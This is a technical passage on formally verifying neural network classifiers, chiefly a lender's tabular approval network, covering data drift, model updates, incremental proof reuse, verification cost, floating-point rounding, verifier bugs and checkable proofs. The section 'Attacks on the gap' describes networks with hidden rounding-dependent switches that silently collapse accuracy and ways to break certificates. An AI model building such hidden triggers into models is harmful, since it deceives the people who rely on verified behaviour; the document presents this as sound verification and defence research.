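If the records are independent, Hoeffding's inequality still holds for the average over a period in which the distribution changed. Certified accuracy over the last 1,000 records is then a fair description of that period but may be a poor forecast for the next 1,000.

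### Changes in the correct labels

Suppose interest rates rise, and applicants with income 0.8 and debt −0.4, who used to repay their loans, now default. The radius-0.2 certificate from the lender's first example is still valid, but all the approvals it guarantees are now mistakes.

The lender can detect this problem from certified accuracy once the true labels arrive, which for loans can take months or years. The certified share is the share of records that have a certificate, whether or not the prediction is right. It needs no labels, so the lender can compute it immediately. But it depends only on the inputs and the network, so the lender cannot use it to detect real drift.

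The certified share is an ambiguous guide to input drift too. A fall suggests that more applicants are close to the boundary between approval and refusal. A rise may be good news, but records far from the training data can also have large margins. In the small approval network, an applicant with debt −0.4 and an income ten standard deviations above the mean has a margin of 10.3 and a certificate up to a radius of about 3.4, although an income that extreme is quite likely a typing error. The ordinary applicant with income 0.8 has a certificate only up to 0.37. Local certificates also don't guarantee good performance on new data, as Flood and colleagues found with their intrusion detector.

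### Updated weights

A certificate lapses when the weights change, unless someone can show that the change is too small to matter. The two-feature network with c = 2.3 is simple enough to work out how small that is. Its margin is

m(x) = 1 × ReLU(z₁) − 1 × ReLU(z₂) + 2.3

and the minimum over the box of radius 1 is 0.3. Each neuron outputs at most 3 in the box. If an update moves each of the two output weights, 1 and −1, by less than δ and changes nothing else, the margin changes by less than 3δ + 3δ = 6δ. The certificate therefore survives if each weight moves by less than 0.05. To check this, the lender only has to compare the old weights with the new ones.

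This limit is cautious. The two outputs never add up to more than 4 in this box, so the exact limit is 0.075. But each output weight in the margin is the difference between the weights of two classes, so if the network stores a separate weight for each class, each stored weight can move by only half as much.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, prove a general limit for changes to the last layer. The limit is the lower bound on the margin divided by the greatest possible length of the last hidden layer's output vector. In the example, this gives 0.3/√18, or about 0.071, for the combined change in both weights. If both weights change equally, that is again 0.05 each. Changes to earlier layers are harder to bound because their effect can grow at every later layer.

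How long such an allowance lasts depends on the training. In an experiment in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021), the largest change per update was around 0.0005. At that rate, an allowance of 0.05 would cover about 100 updates, even if every change went in the same direction. Retraining from scratch puts no such limit on the change. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* reports that a different random seed alone can change the certified share by tens of percentage points.

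Wei and Liu allow for weight changes in the proof itself by replacing each weight with a range and bounding the network's output for all weights within the ranges. If the output weights in the example may vary by 0.04 in either direction, the margin is still at least 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06, so one proof covers every update that stays within the ranges. Wider ranges keep the proof valid through larger updates but make the bounds looser.

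Tabular foundation models keep their weights fixed on a stream and adapt by replacing the labelled rows in their input (the context). A certificate covers only one context, so it still lapses when the next labelled row is added.

### Updated scaling

Many stream systems standardise inputs with a running mean and standard deviation, which they update as records arrive. These updates can invalidate a lender's certificate even if the network's weights stay the same.

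If an income column has a mean of 40,000 and its standard deviation rises from 10,000 to 12,000, a radius of 0.1 allows a change of 1,200 instead of 1,000. An applicant earning 52,000 now enters the network as 1.0 instead of 1.2, so the network may give a different answer.

The old certificate covered standardised incomes from 1.1 to 1.3. It is still true of the network, but under the new scaling that range means incomes from 53,200 to 55,600, so the applicant for whom the lender made the certificate is no longer in the box.

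If an engineer folds the scaling into the first layer, as in the ACAS Xu example, the update becomes an ordinary weight change. The weight per unit of income falls by a sixth, which is a large change for methods that reuse proofs. The safest policy is to freeze the scaling between model updates, state each radius in the column's own unit, and treat new scaling as a new network. To keep an allowance of 1,000 in the example, the lender would reduce the radius to about 0.083.

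### Starting from an old proof

After a small update to the network, much of the old proof may still be useful. Ugare and colleagues' tool IVAN reuses the splits from the earlier branch-and-bound run. Suppose the verifier had proved the two-feature record by splitting z₁ and then z₂. It would have computed seven bounds: one for the whole box, two for the cases of z₁, and four for the final cases. For the updated network, IVAN can start with the four final cases.

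IVAN also removes splits that did little to raise the bound. The split of z₁ did not raise it at all, so IVAN would drop that split and keep only the cases z₂ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0. If the output weights have each moved by 0.04 in the unfavourable direction, the new bounds for these cases are 0.14 and 2.3. Both are positive, so two bounds are enough to prove the record. This is a full proof for the new network because IVAN recomputes every bound with the new weights. If a case fails, IVAN splits it further as usual.

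Ugare and colleagues report that after quantisation, which rounds a network's weights to fewer bits, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. In one hard case the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. When they instead changed every weight at random by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as starting again, but at 10% it was slower on four of the five networks. They did not test networks retrained on new data, so the gain after a typical stream update is unknown.

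A small tabular network would probably gain little from IVAN. On a fully connected MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, IVAN completed 83 easy proofs in 16.3 seconds, about 0.2 seconds each, with hardly any speed-up. The comparison also used an older style of verifier that runs on a CPU. If alpha-beta-CROWN needs two seconds per record, rerunning it is simpler.

Another approach, proof transfer, reuses an intermediate result called a template. A template is a box around the neuron values at some inner layer, with a proof that every point in the box leads to the required answer (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*). If the values for a new query fall inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) applied this to many altered versions of one image. Later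 work carried templates over to modified networks, but Ugare and colleagues point out that this method works only with incomplete verifiers and certain kinds of image change, so it doesn't directly suit a box of inputs around a loan applicant's data.

Templates can also slow verification down if few queries match them. In a network with three layers that take equal time to verify, a match with a template after the first layer would save two thirds of the time. If making and checking templates adds 10% to the normal time and 60% of queries match, the total is 1 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 of the normal time. If only 10% match, it is 1.03. Das and colleagues built a tool that estimates the match rate from a few queries and drops the templates if they are unlikely to help. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

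When new records arrive but the network hasn't changed, the lender can apply the same idea to the inputs. The two-feature network gives one answer throughout the box of radius 1 around the average applicant, so anyone within 0.9 of the average on both features is certified at radius 0.1 without a new run. If the features were independent and followed bell curves, this would cover about 40% of applicants. With eight features it would cover only 2.5%, and a box that large would be much harder to certify.

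*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of neuron signs that an earlier search ruled out. In the earlier example with a third neuron, the weights alone made one combination of signs impossible, so the verifier can skip it for every later record until the weights change.

### Retraining without losing certificates

The lender can also restrict the update instead of repairing proofs afterwards. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) store a range for every neuron with each certificate. During retraining, they add a few points sampled from each certified region, labelled by the old network, and penalise changes that push neurons outside their ranges. They then check each certificate, verify the property again if the check fails, and adjust the biases if that fails too.

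| Dataset | Certificates before | Kept by ordinary retraining | Kept by Pham and Sun's method | Accuracy after each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 37 | 42 | 89.3%, 89.4% |
| MNIST | 25 | 0 | 25 | 46.9%, 74.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 37.0%, 33.0% |
| Census | 10 | 10 | 10 | 81.9%, 82.6% |

The image networks were trained on five classes and then only on the other five, which is a much harsher change than most drift. The new data for ACAS Xu and Census were closer to the old, which Pham and Sun suspect is why most of those certificates still held. Census is the only tabular dataset in the experiment, and its ten certificates concern fairness between pairs of people. All ten still held after ordinary retraining, so the experiment doesn't show that the method is necessary for tabular networks.

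The method added little training time, and the sampled points alone preserved 101 of the 102 certificates. Accuracy fell more when the network learned MNIST two digits at a time. All 25 certificates still held after four rounds of retraining, but accuracy was 34.2% when retraining used none of the old data and 89.5% when it used a fifth of it.

The method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) computes a region of weights in which the specification provably holds, then moves each update to a point inside that region. In the two-feature network, the region could allow the first output weight to vary from 0.96 to 1.04. If training lowered the weight to 0.93, the method would raise it to 0.96. The method works with any new data and any training algorithm.

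Both methods are useful only if the old guarantee is still worth having. After real drift it may not be. If an approved applicant would now default, preserving the certificate also preserves the wrong approval. Pham and Sun acknowledge that old and new data can contradict each other, and they advise training a new model in that case. It makes more sense to preserve requirements that drift should not affect, such as equal treatment of men and women, than individual decisions.

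### The cost of certifying each record

Predictions take much less time than proofs. The dedicated stream learners that Verma and colleagues tested took between 0.3 and 8.5 milliseconds per record on average, and the most accurate foundation model took 167 milliseconds. If each proof takes two seconds, as alpha-beta-CROWN typically needed on ACAS Xu, one GPU can certify 43,200 records a day and would need about 25 hours for the 45,312 records in the Electricity dataset.

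Verification is fast enough for the Electricity dataset, where each record covers half an hour, as it would be for most lenders. But a network gateway with 1,000 new connections a second would need 2,000 GPUs to verify them all.

Batching considerably reduces the time per record, because a GPU can bound many records at once, as it does with the cases in branch-and-bound. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the earlier estimate was about nine million operations per record, or nine billion for 1,000 records. The V100, a GPU used in the competition, can perform 15.7 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic would take less than a millisecond. Moving data and starting each step would take longer, but the time per record should still be tiny. The largest table of coefficients would need about 40 megabytes for the whole batch.

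Only the records that these bounds leave undecided need branch-and-bound. If the bounds settle 90% of the records and the rest take two seconds each, the average is about 0.2 seconds per record, and one GPU can handle over 400,000 records a day. The 90% is only an illustration, and the share could be far lower for wide boxes like those of ACAS Xu.

On a faster stream, the operator can certify a random sample. Certifying 1,000 records a day takes about 33 minutes at two seconds each and gives an estimate of that day's certified share with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Random sampling also handles runs of similar records, because the draws are independent even if the records are not, but it leaves most individual decisions without a certificate.

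Testing every record takes less computation with globally robust networks, which come with a function that checks each output as the network produces it. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) study such networks in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. One way to build the check is to compute in advance how fast the margin can change. In the two-feature network, the margin changes by at most 3ε within any box of radius ε, so a record has a certificate whenever its margin exceeds 3ε. For c = 2.3, this certifies the average applicant up to a radius of 0.77, although the true limit is 1.15. The operator has to recompute the rate after each update, but checking a record then takes a single comparison.

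### Evidence from streams

No published study appears to verify a neural network on Electricity, Covertype or Airlines, three standard stream datasets. The case for using certificates on tabular streams therefore rests only on how the proofs work and on experiments in other settings.

In the closest experiment, Wei and Liu verified a network at 100 successive time steps while either the input region or the weights changed slightly. The network had nine inputs and predicted a person's movements from recent velocities.

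| What changed | Time from scratch | Time with reuse | Share of the region verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input region | 11.2 seconds | 0.95 seconds | 99.9%, then 97.0% |
| All weights | 11.6 seconds | 0.43 seconds | 93.7%, then 93.1% |
| Last layer only | 11.4 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 94.4%, then 93.7% |

The savings came from keeping the old splits of the input region, using ranges of weights, and storing results for unchanged layers. Consecutive problems can therefore share a lot of work, but these certificates were incomplete because part of the region was still unproved, as the last column shows. The drift was also artificial, with one limit on the inputs moving by 0.001 per step, and the network was not a classifier. Savings fell when the changes were faster, so abrupt drift would probably remove much of the benefit.

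Another reason for the lack of evidence is that the dedicated stream learners in Verma and colleagues' comparison are tree methods and a nearest-neighbour method, which alpha-beta-CROWN is not designed to verify.

### A workable routine

A lender can still use certificates sensibly by freezing the weights and scaling between scheduled updates. Each certificate should record the model version, the scaling, and the radius in the original units.

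When an application arrives, the lender runs the verifier on it with a time limit of perhaps ten seconds and files any certificate with the decision. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, a loan officer can review the case, since a small change in the data might reverse the decision.

The lender then tracks the certified share over the last 1,000 applications and compares it with the previous 1,000. If the records are independent and nothing has changed, the chance of a fall of more than 5.5 points is at most 5%. Hundreds of these comparisons will produce false alarms, but raising the threshold to 8.3 points reduces the chance to 0.1% per comparison. The lender should count timeouts separately, because a slower computer could otherwise look like drift. The lender should also track certified accuracy once the true labels arrive, to catch real drift.

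After each update, the lender verifies the new version on a recent sample before using it, and again on every application still open. Verifying 1,000 records takes about half an hour.

Updating a model less often makes its certificates last longer, but the model may become less accurate as the data changes. Verma and colleagues tested this with a foundation model. Refreshing its context after every 1,000 records instead of every record lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 80.8% on the NOAA weather stream and from 90.6% to 71.0% on a stream of smart-meter data. The effect may differ for a small network, so a lender should replay past applications with several update intervals and choose the longest one that lowers accuracy only slightly.

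## How far the proof holds for the deployed classifier

A certificate describes a mathematical function of real numbers, but the program that makes the lender's decisions rounds its numbers and depends on other code to prepare its inputs and act on its scores. The verifier is also a program and can contain bugs. Rounding errors are tiny and the best verifiers rarely make a known mistake, but people expect a stronger guarantee from a proof.

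### Rounding and the order of additions

Computers usually store weights and inputs as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24, or about seven decimal digits, and the 64-bit format keeps 53, or about 16 decimal digits. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number the format can represent.

Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change a sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding another 1 gives the same result. A program that adds the two 1s first gets the correct total, 16,777,218.

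A neuron adds one product per input, and a GPU typically splits a long sum into parts that it adds at the same time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists hardware, memory size, software libraries and the number of inputs processed together among the factors that affect the order of the additions. In some systems the order varies from run to run. The same applicant may therefore get slightly different scores on two computers, or on one computer when scored alone and when scored in a batch.

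With standardised features, the differences usually appear around the seventh significant digit, so they can change the decision for an applicant with a margin of 0.0000001 but not for one with a margin of 1.1.

### Large amounts of money

Pixel values are small, but a table may contain amounts in the millions. Above 16,777,216, the 32-bit floating-point format can represent only every second whole number, and near one billion it can represent only every 64th. An amount recorded in cents reaches the first limit at $167,772.16.

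Suppose a business lender's classifier reads unscaled columns and approves a company if its assets exceed its liabilities. For a company with assets of 20,000,001 and liabilities of 20,000,000, the margin is 1. If each column can move by 0.4, the margin is still at least 0.2, so a verifier using exact arithmetic certifies the approval. But a classifier running in 32-bit floating point stores both amounts as 20,000,000 and computes a margin of 0, so whether it approves the company depends on how it breaks ties.

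Standardising the column in 64-bit arithmetic before converting it to 32 bits largely avoids this. With a standard deviation of $15,000, adjacent 32-bit values between 1 and 2 then represent incomes less than a fifth of a cent apart. Few lenders care about a one-dollar difference in income, so the problem matters mainly when a classifier subtracts one large column from another.

### Attacks on the gap

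In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) deliberately broke certificates in this way from MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed integer programming. They darkened a test image until the verifier could only just prove it robust, then used the verifier to find a nearly misclassified point in the box. They then changed that point's pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 at a time. With 64 images and five ways of running the networks, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these.

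These images were unusual because the researchers had adjusted them to lie at the edge of what the verifier could prove. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) found violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images, so borderline cases can also occur naturally.

Loose bounds give some accidental protection against false certification. Plain CROWN certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened versions, because its bounds were too loose to certify such close cases. Alpha-beta-CROWN probably has less protection, since branch-and-bound keeps tightening the bounds until they are positive. Jia and Rinard also produced a false certification from CROWN, using a network they had built for the purpose.

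Szász and colleagues built networks whose output depends on the computer they run on. A neuron that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. They used such neurons as hidden switches in a digit classifier, which was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other. The accuracy of another version depended on the order of additions. In PyTorch on a GPU, it was 0.11% accurate when it classified images one by one and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

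They then ran several well-known verifiers on these networks. Beta-CROWN detected the switch in the easiest of the three order-based networks but missed it in the other two and in the precision-based network. No verifier detected all the switches. The hardest switch did not operate in any of the eight settings they tried, but a verifier that covered every possible order would have detected it.

An earlier attack, by Zombori and colleagues in 2021, exploited rounding in the verifier's optimisation solver. According to Szász and colleagues, verifiers based on bound propagation don't have this weakness, and beta-CROWN withstood the attack in 64-bit arithmetic. But alpha-beta-CROWN may be vulnerable when it uses a mixed integer solver, which its developers recommend for small fully connected networks.

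The hidden switches are a serious concern if a lender buys its network from a stranger, but if it trains its own, the realistic risk is that the proof doesn't hold for a few borderline applicants.

### Making a proof cover the rounding

Jia and Rinard warn against verifying a slightly larger radius to absorb the errors, because nothing guarantees that the difference will be enough. Directed rounding is sounder because the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its own rounding can only make the result more cautious. To cover the deployed network too, the calculation has to allow for its precision and order of additions. Szász and colleagues expect this to be practical only with strong assumptions, such as a system that always adds in the same known order. PyRAT, the verifier that came third in 2026, offers floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU.

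A standard result in numerical analysis covers every order at once. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of n products differs from its exact value by at most about

n × 0.00000006 × (the sum of the products' absolute values)

If a neuron adds 100 products whose absolute values total 20, the error is at most 0.00012. If the output weights that form the margin have absolute values totalling 10, errors of this size in the last hidden layer change the margin by at most 0.0012. A lender can add up these limits for all the layers and require the margin to exceed the total instead of zero. For one of the rigged neurons, which adds over 500 terms including two enormous ones, the formula gives a limit of about 1,000, so this check would detect it. The formula assumes true 32-bit arithmetic, not the reduced-precision modes that some GPUs use.

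Quantisation removes the problem by restricting the values that weights and neuron outputs can take. If they are all multiples of 0.01, every product of a weight and an output is a multiple of 0.0001. Rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 0.0001 then gives the exact answer, whatever order the terms are added in, as long as the accumulated error stays below 0.00005. The lender must verify the quantised network, since it is a different function from the original.

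A more direct approach is to verify the program's code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) studies verification tools built for ordinary software. These tools can account for floating-point arithmetic and other implementation details.

### Errors in the verifiers

Most of a verifier's code searches for proofs, and a bug there can produce a false one. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers recorded these results:

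| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | none listed | 1,947 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| PyRAT | none listed | 1,586 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| Agate | 955 | 254 |

The middle column combines two kinds of fault. A tool is counted wrong if it reports a proof and another tool produces a valid counterexample. When tools disagree, a tool is also counted wrong if it reports a violation without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer traced part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Only a false proof would give a lender a worthless certificate, but the published totals don't separate the two faults.

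The totals also exclude false proofs that no other tool refutes. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark with image transformers, and no participant found a counterexample. The organisers later established that a problem with an external solver had made the results unsound.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples. Previously, a counterexample could lie slightly outside the specified region, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Now the input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the lender's specification allows incomes from 0.6 to 1.0, a counterexample with an income of 0.59999 no longer counts.

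The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is correct and refutes any tool that reported a proof. If the output is within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool still gets full points, but its result doesn't refute the other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise. Fixing the version makes the check repeatable, but another computer could still give a different answer very close to the boundary.

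### Planting counterexamples

A better test of a verifier uses problems with known answers. One example is the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which alpha-beta-CROWN solved completely. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides harder tests, built by training networks to misclassify chosen points.

They generated random inputs with random labels and, for half of the inputs, picked a point near the edge of the box around the input. They trained each network to output the wrong class at these points, but only until that class led by 0.01. They also trained it to resist attacks elsewhere in the boxes, reusing attack points from the last 300 rounds so that it stayed resistant to them. Finally, they ran much stronger attacks and discarded every planted counterexample that these found, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks.

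When it split neurons, alpha-beta-CROWN reported proofs for ten of these false specifications. NeuralSAT made the same errors. Zhou and colleagues traced them to auto_LiRPA, the library that both tools use to compute bounds. Average pooling replaces blocks of an image with their averages, and the library handled it as if the blocks never overlapped or left gaps. The developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou also reported false proofs, on networks with tanh activations and on transformers, and the cause is still unknown.

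Average pooling has no use in an ordinary tabular network. The benchmark's four fully connected networks, which have ten inputs each, are a closer match, and no verifier reported a false proof for any of their 31 planted counterexamples. This is limited evidence that alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs are reliable, because it found only two of the 31 and reached its 100-second limit on the rest without giving an answer that could be wrong.

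The benchmark is also less useful if developers know the answers. Kaulen and colleagues report that all of its instances in the 2025 competition had counterexamples, so a tool could have avoided penalties on them by never reporting a proof. The original design includes inputs without planted counterexamples to prevent this.

The pooling bug is a reason for a lender to choose a second verifier that doesn't share a library with the first. Comparing alpha-beta-CROWN with NeuralSAT would not have exposed the bug, but PyRAT produced no false proofs in these tests. The lender can also run the deployed program on a few thousand random points in each certified box. Any change of class would reveal a fault somewhere, but seeing no change would not rule one out.

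### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

The question of trust is more pressing for Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote the code under their instructions. It combines many of the methods in older verifiers, including tuned slopes, mixed integer programming and branch-and-bound on a GPU. It came second in both tracks of the 2026 competition, with no recorded incorrect result.

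Anyone can check alpha-beta-CROWN's 1,161 counterexamples in the regular track by running the network on them, without trusting the code. Its 1,947 proofs have weaker support, because the competition shows only that no other tool refuted them. If errors occurred at random and were always detected, finding none in 1,947 proofs would put the error rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. But bugs usually affect particular operations or settings, so a tool can be right thousands of times and then wrong on every network that contains a certain layer.

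The same caution applies to verifiers written by people. NeuralSAT and nnenum have been in development for years and have far worse records, and alpha-beta-CROWN's pooling bug survived until someone built a test that could reveal it. Vibecheck's result is good evidence that an AI tool can write a fast verifier with few obvious errors. But neither that result nor alpha-beta-CROWN's similar record justifies using either verifier alone for a decision that depends on a proof.

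### Proofs that another program can check

Users would not have to trust the verifier if it output its proof for a separate program to check. For the two-feature network with c = 2.3, the proof could consist of the split at z₂ = 0 and the slope of the other neuron's lower line in each case (1 and 0). The checker would confirm that the two cases cover the box and that both slopes lie between 0 and 1. It would then recompute the two lower bounds, 0.3 and 2.3, and confirm that they are positive.

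The checker needs no search, gradient ascent or GPU, and it can work in exact fractions because every floating-point weight is itself a fraction. It can be a short program that people can inspect, or even prove correct. The verifier can then be as complicated as its developers like, and it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI tool wrote it.

The main difficulty is the size of the proof. A small tabular network may need only a few cases, but alpha-beta-CROWN's search on one CIFAR-10 network averaged more than 200,000. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing methods are tied to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Even a checked proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so rounding in the deployed program has to be accounted for separately.

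### A certifier verified in Dafny

Tobler and colleagues verified the certifier itself. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check that code meets a formal specification. The certifier performs the kind of quick check that suits fast data streams, using a precomputed limit on how fast each margin can change.

The limit on how fast the margin can change comes from multiplying the largest factors by which the layers can stretch a distance. In the two-feature network, the first layer stretches distances by at most √8, or about 2.83, and ReLU never increases them. Subtracting one neuron's output from the other's contributes a factor of at most √2, so the margin changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. The average applicant's margin is 2.3, which gives a certificate up to a distance of 0.575. The method is quick but conservative, since the true distance limit is about 1.29.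 It uses straight-line distance, so covering a box of radius ε with eight features requires a certificate up to a distance of √8 × ε.

The stretching factor of a large matrix requires an approximation, and the direction of the error matters. An earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues used the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector and approaches the true factor from below. Too small a factor gives too large a certified radius. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose and approaches from above. For the first layer of the example, with a starting vector of (1, 1), the two methods give:

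| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.765 | 2.872 |
| 2 | 2.824 | 2.830 |
| True value | 2.828 | 2.828 |

Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the earlier program. One flaw made the program underestimate the limit when weights were small. To exploit it, they repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which left the classifier's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58, but attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified.

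Another flaw made it certify, at every radius, any record whose class scores were all equal, although a tie lies on the boundary between classes. The third flaw was a rounding error that could reduce the limit to zero for extremely small weights. The Dafny version avoids this error by calculating with exact fractions.

On a laptop, computing the limits took 17 minutes for a digit classifier with eight layers of 128 neurons and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. The CIFAR-10 run took so long partly because the network has thousands of inputs, so a table with a few dozen columns should take much less time. Once the limits were known, each record took about 8 milliseconds. At a distance of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of the digits, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one.

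The method gives useful certificates only for networks trained to keep the limit small. It also doesn't support biases yet, so it could not handle the constant c in the example. Its proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts and treats the network's arithmetic as exact. For a lender with an ordinary existing network, alpha-beta-CROWN is still the practical choice.

### Code outside the verified file

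All these methods verify only what is in the network file. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that verifiers usually read a translation of the network into ONNX, a format without a formal definition. The ONNX documentation, for example, describes the convolution operator in one sentence. A lender can avoid relying on the translation by deploying the same ONNX file that it verified.

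Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the distance between real objects and the numbers a network takes as input. In a tabular system, encoders, scalers and missing-value rules turn an application into numbers, and a decision rule turns the network's scores into an answer. If any of these steps contains a mistake, the certificate may still be true but apply to the wrong applicant. Suppose training used the order own, rent, mortgage, while the deployed encoder sorts the categories alphabetically as mortgage, own, rent. A renter is then encoded as (0, 0, 1), which meant a mortgage in training. A misspelled category may become (0, 0, 0), which matches no category.

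A missing value can also make a certificate misleading. Suppose an applicant to the small approval network has debt −0.4 and no recorded income. If the program fills in the mean, the standardised income is 0 and the margin is 0.3, which is enough for a certificate at a radius of 0.05. The certificate covers only incomes from 39,250 to 40,750, but the network would refuse the same applicant if the true income were below 35,500. The lender should instead let a missing column vary over its whole plausible range, and send the case to a loan officer if the verifier finds a counterexample.

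The decision threshold also matters. Choosing the class with the higher score is the same as using a 50% threshold, but a cautious lender may approve only applicants with a predicted probability of at least 80%. With two classes, that requires a margin of at least ln 4, or about 1.39. The applicant with a margin of 1.1 has a predicted probability of 75%, so the lender refuses them even though the certificate guarantees approval.

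In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues present a tool for closing the embedding gap in programs that mix networks with ordinary code. Users can state a requirement in terms of the original problem. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, users can also connect the network's proof to an Agda proof about the whole system. Agda is a language for computer-checked proofs.

### Moving some of that code into the network

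Even without a proof of the whole system, a lender can include part of the surrounding code in the file it verifies. Competition benchmarks already do this. The power grid networks include the formulas that check for constraint violations, and the cersyve networks include the behaviour of the system they control.

Several common steps need only additions and ReLU neurons, so they add no new kind of operation. To cap income at a maximum C, for example, the network can compute C − ReLU(C − income). To refuse anyone whose debt exceeds half their income, it can compute the smaller of the margin m and r = 0.5 × income − debt, which is m − ReLU(m − r). The lender then approves only if the result is positive.

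| Step | How to cover it |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Put it in the first layer |
| Capping extreme values | Add a ReLU neuron |
| Probability threshold | Subtract a constant from the approval score |
| Refusal rule on income and debt | Carry both columns to the output and take the smaller number |
| One-hot encoding | Test the encoder on every category |
| Missing values | Verify the column's whole plausible range |
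| Age bands and other jumps | Verify each band separately |

A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it can't exactly reproduce a value that changes suddenly on a birthday. An encoder with 50 categories doesn't need a proof, because testing all 50 covers every case.

If the scaling is moved into the network, the network reads the unscaled column, so a 32-bit file again can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216. The lender can use 64-bit numbers for the first layer, or keep the scaling outside the network and test it separately.
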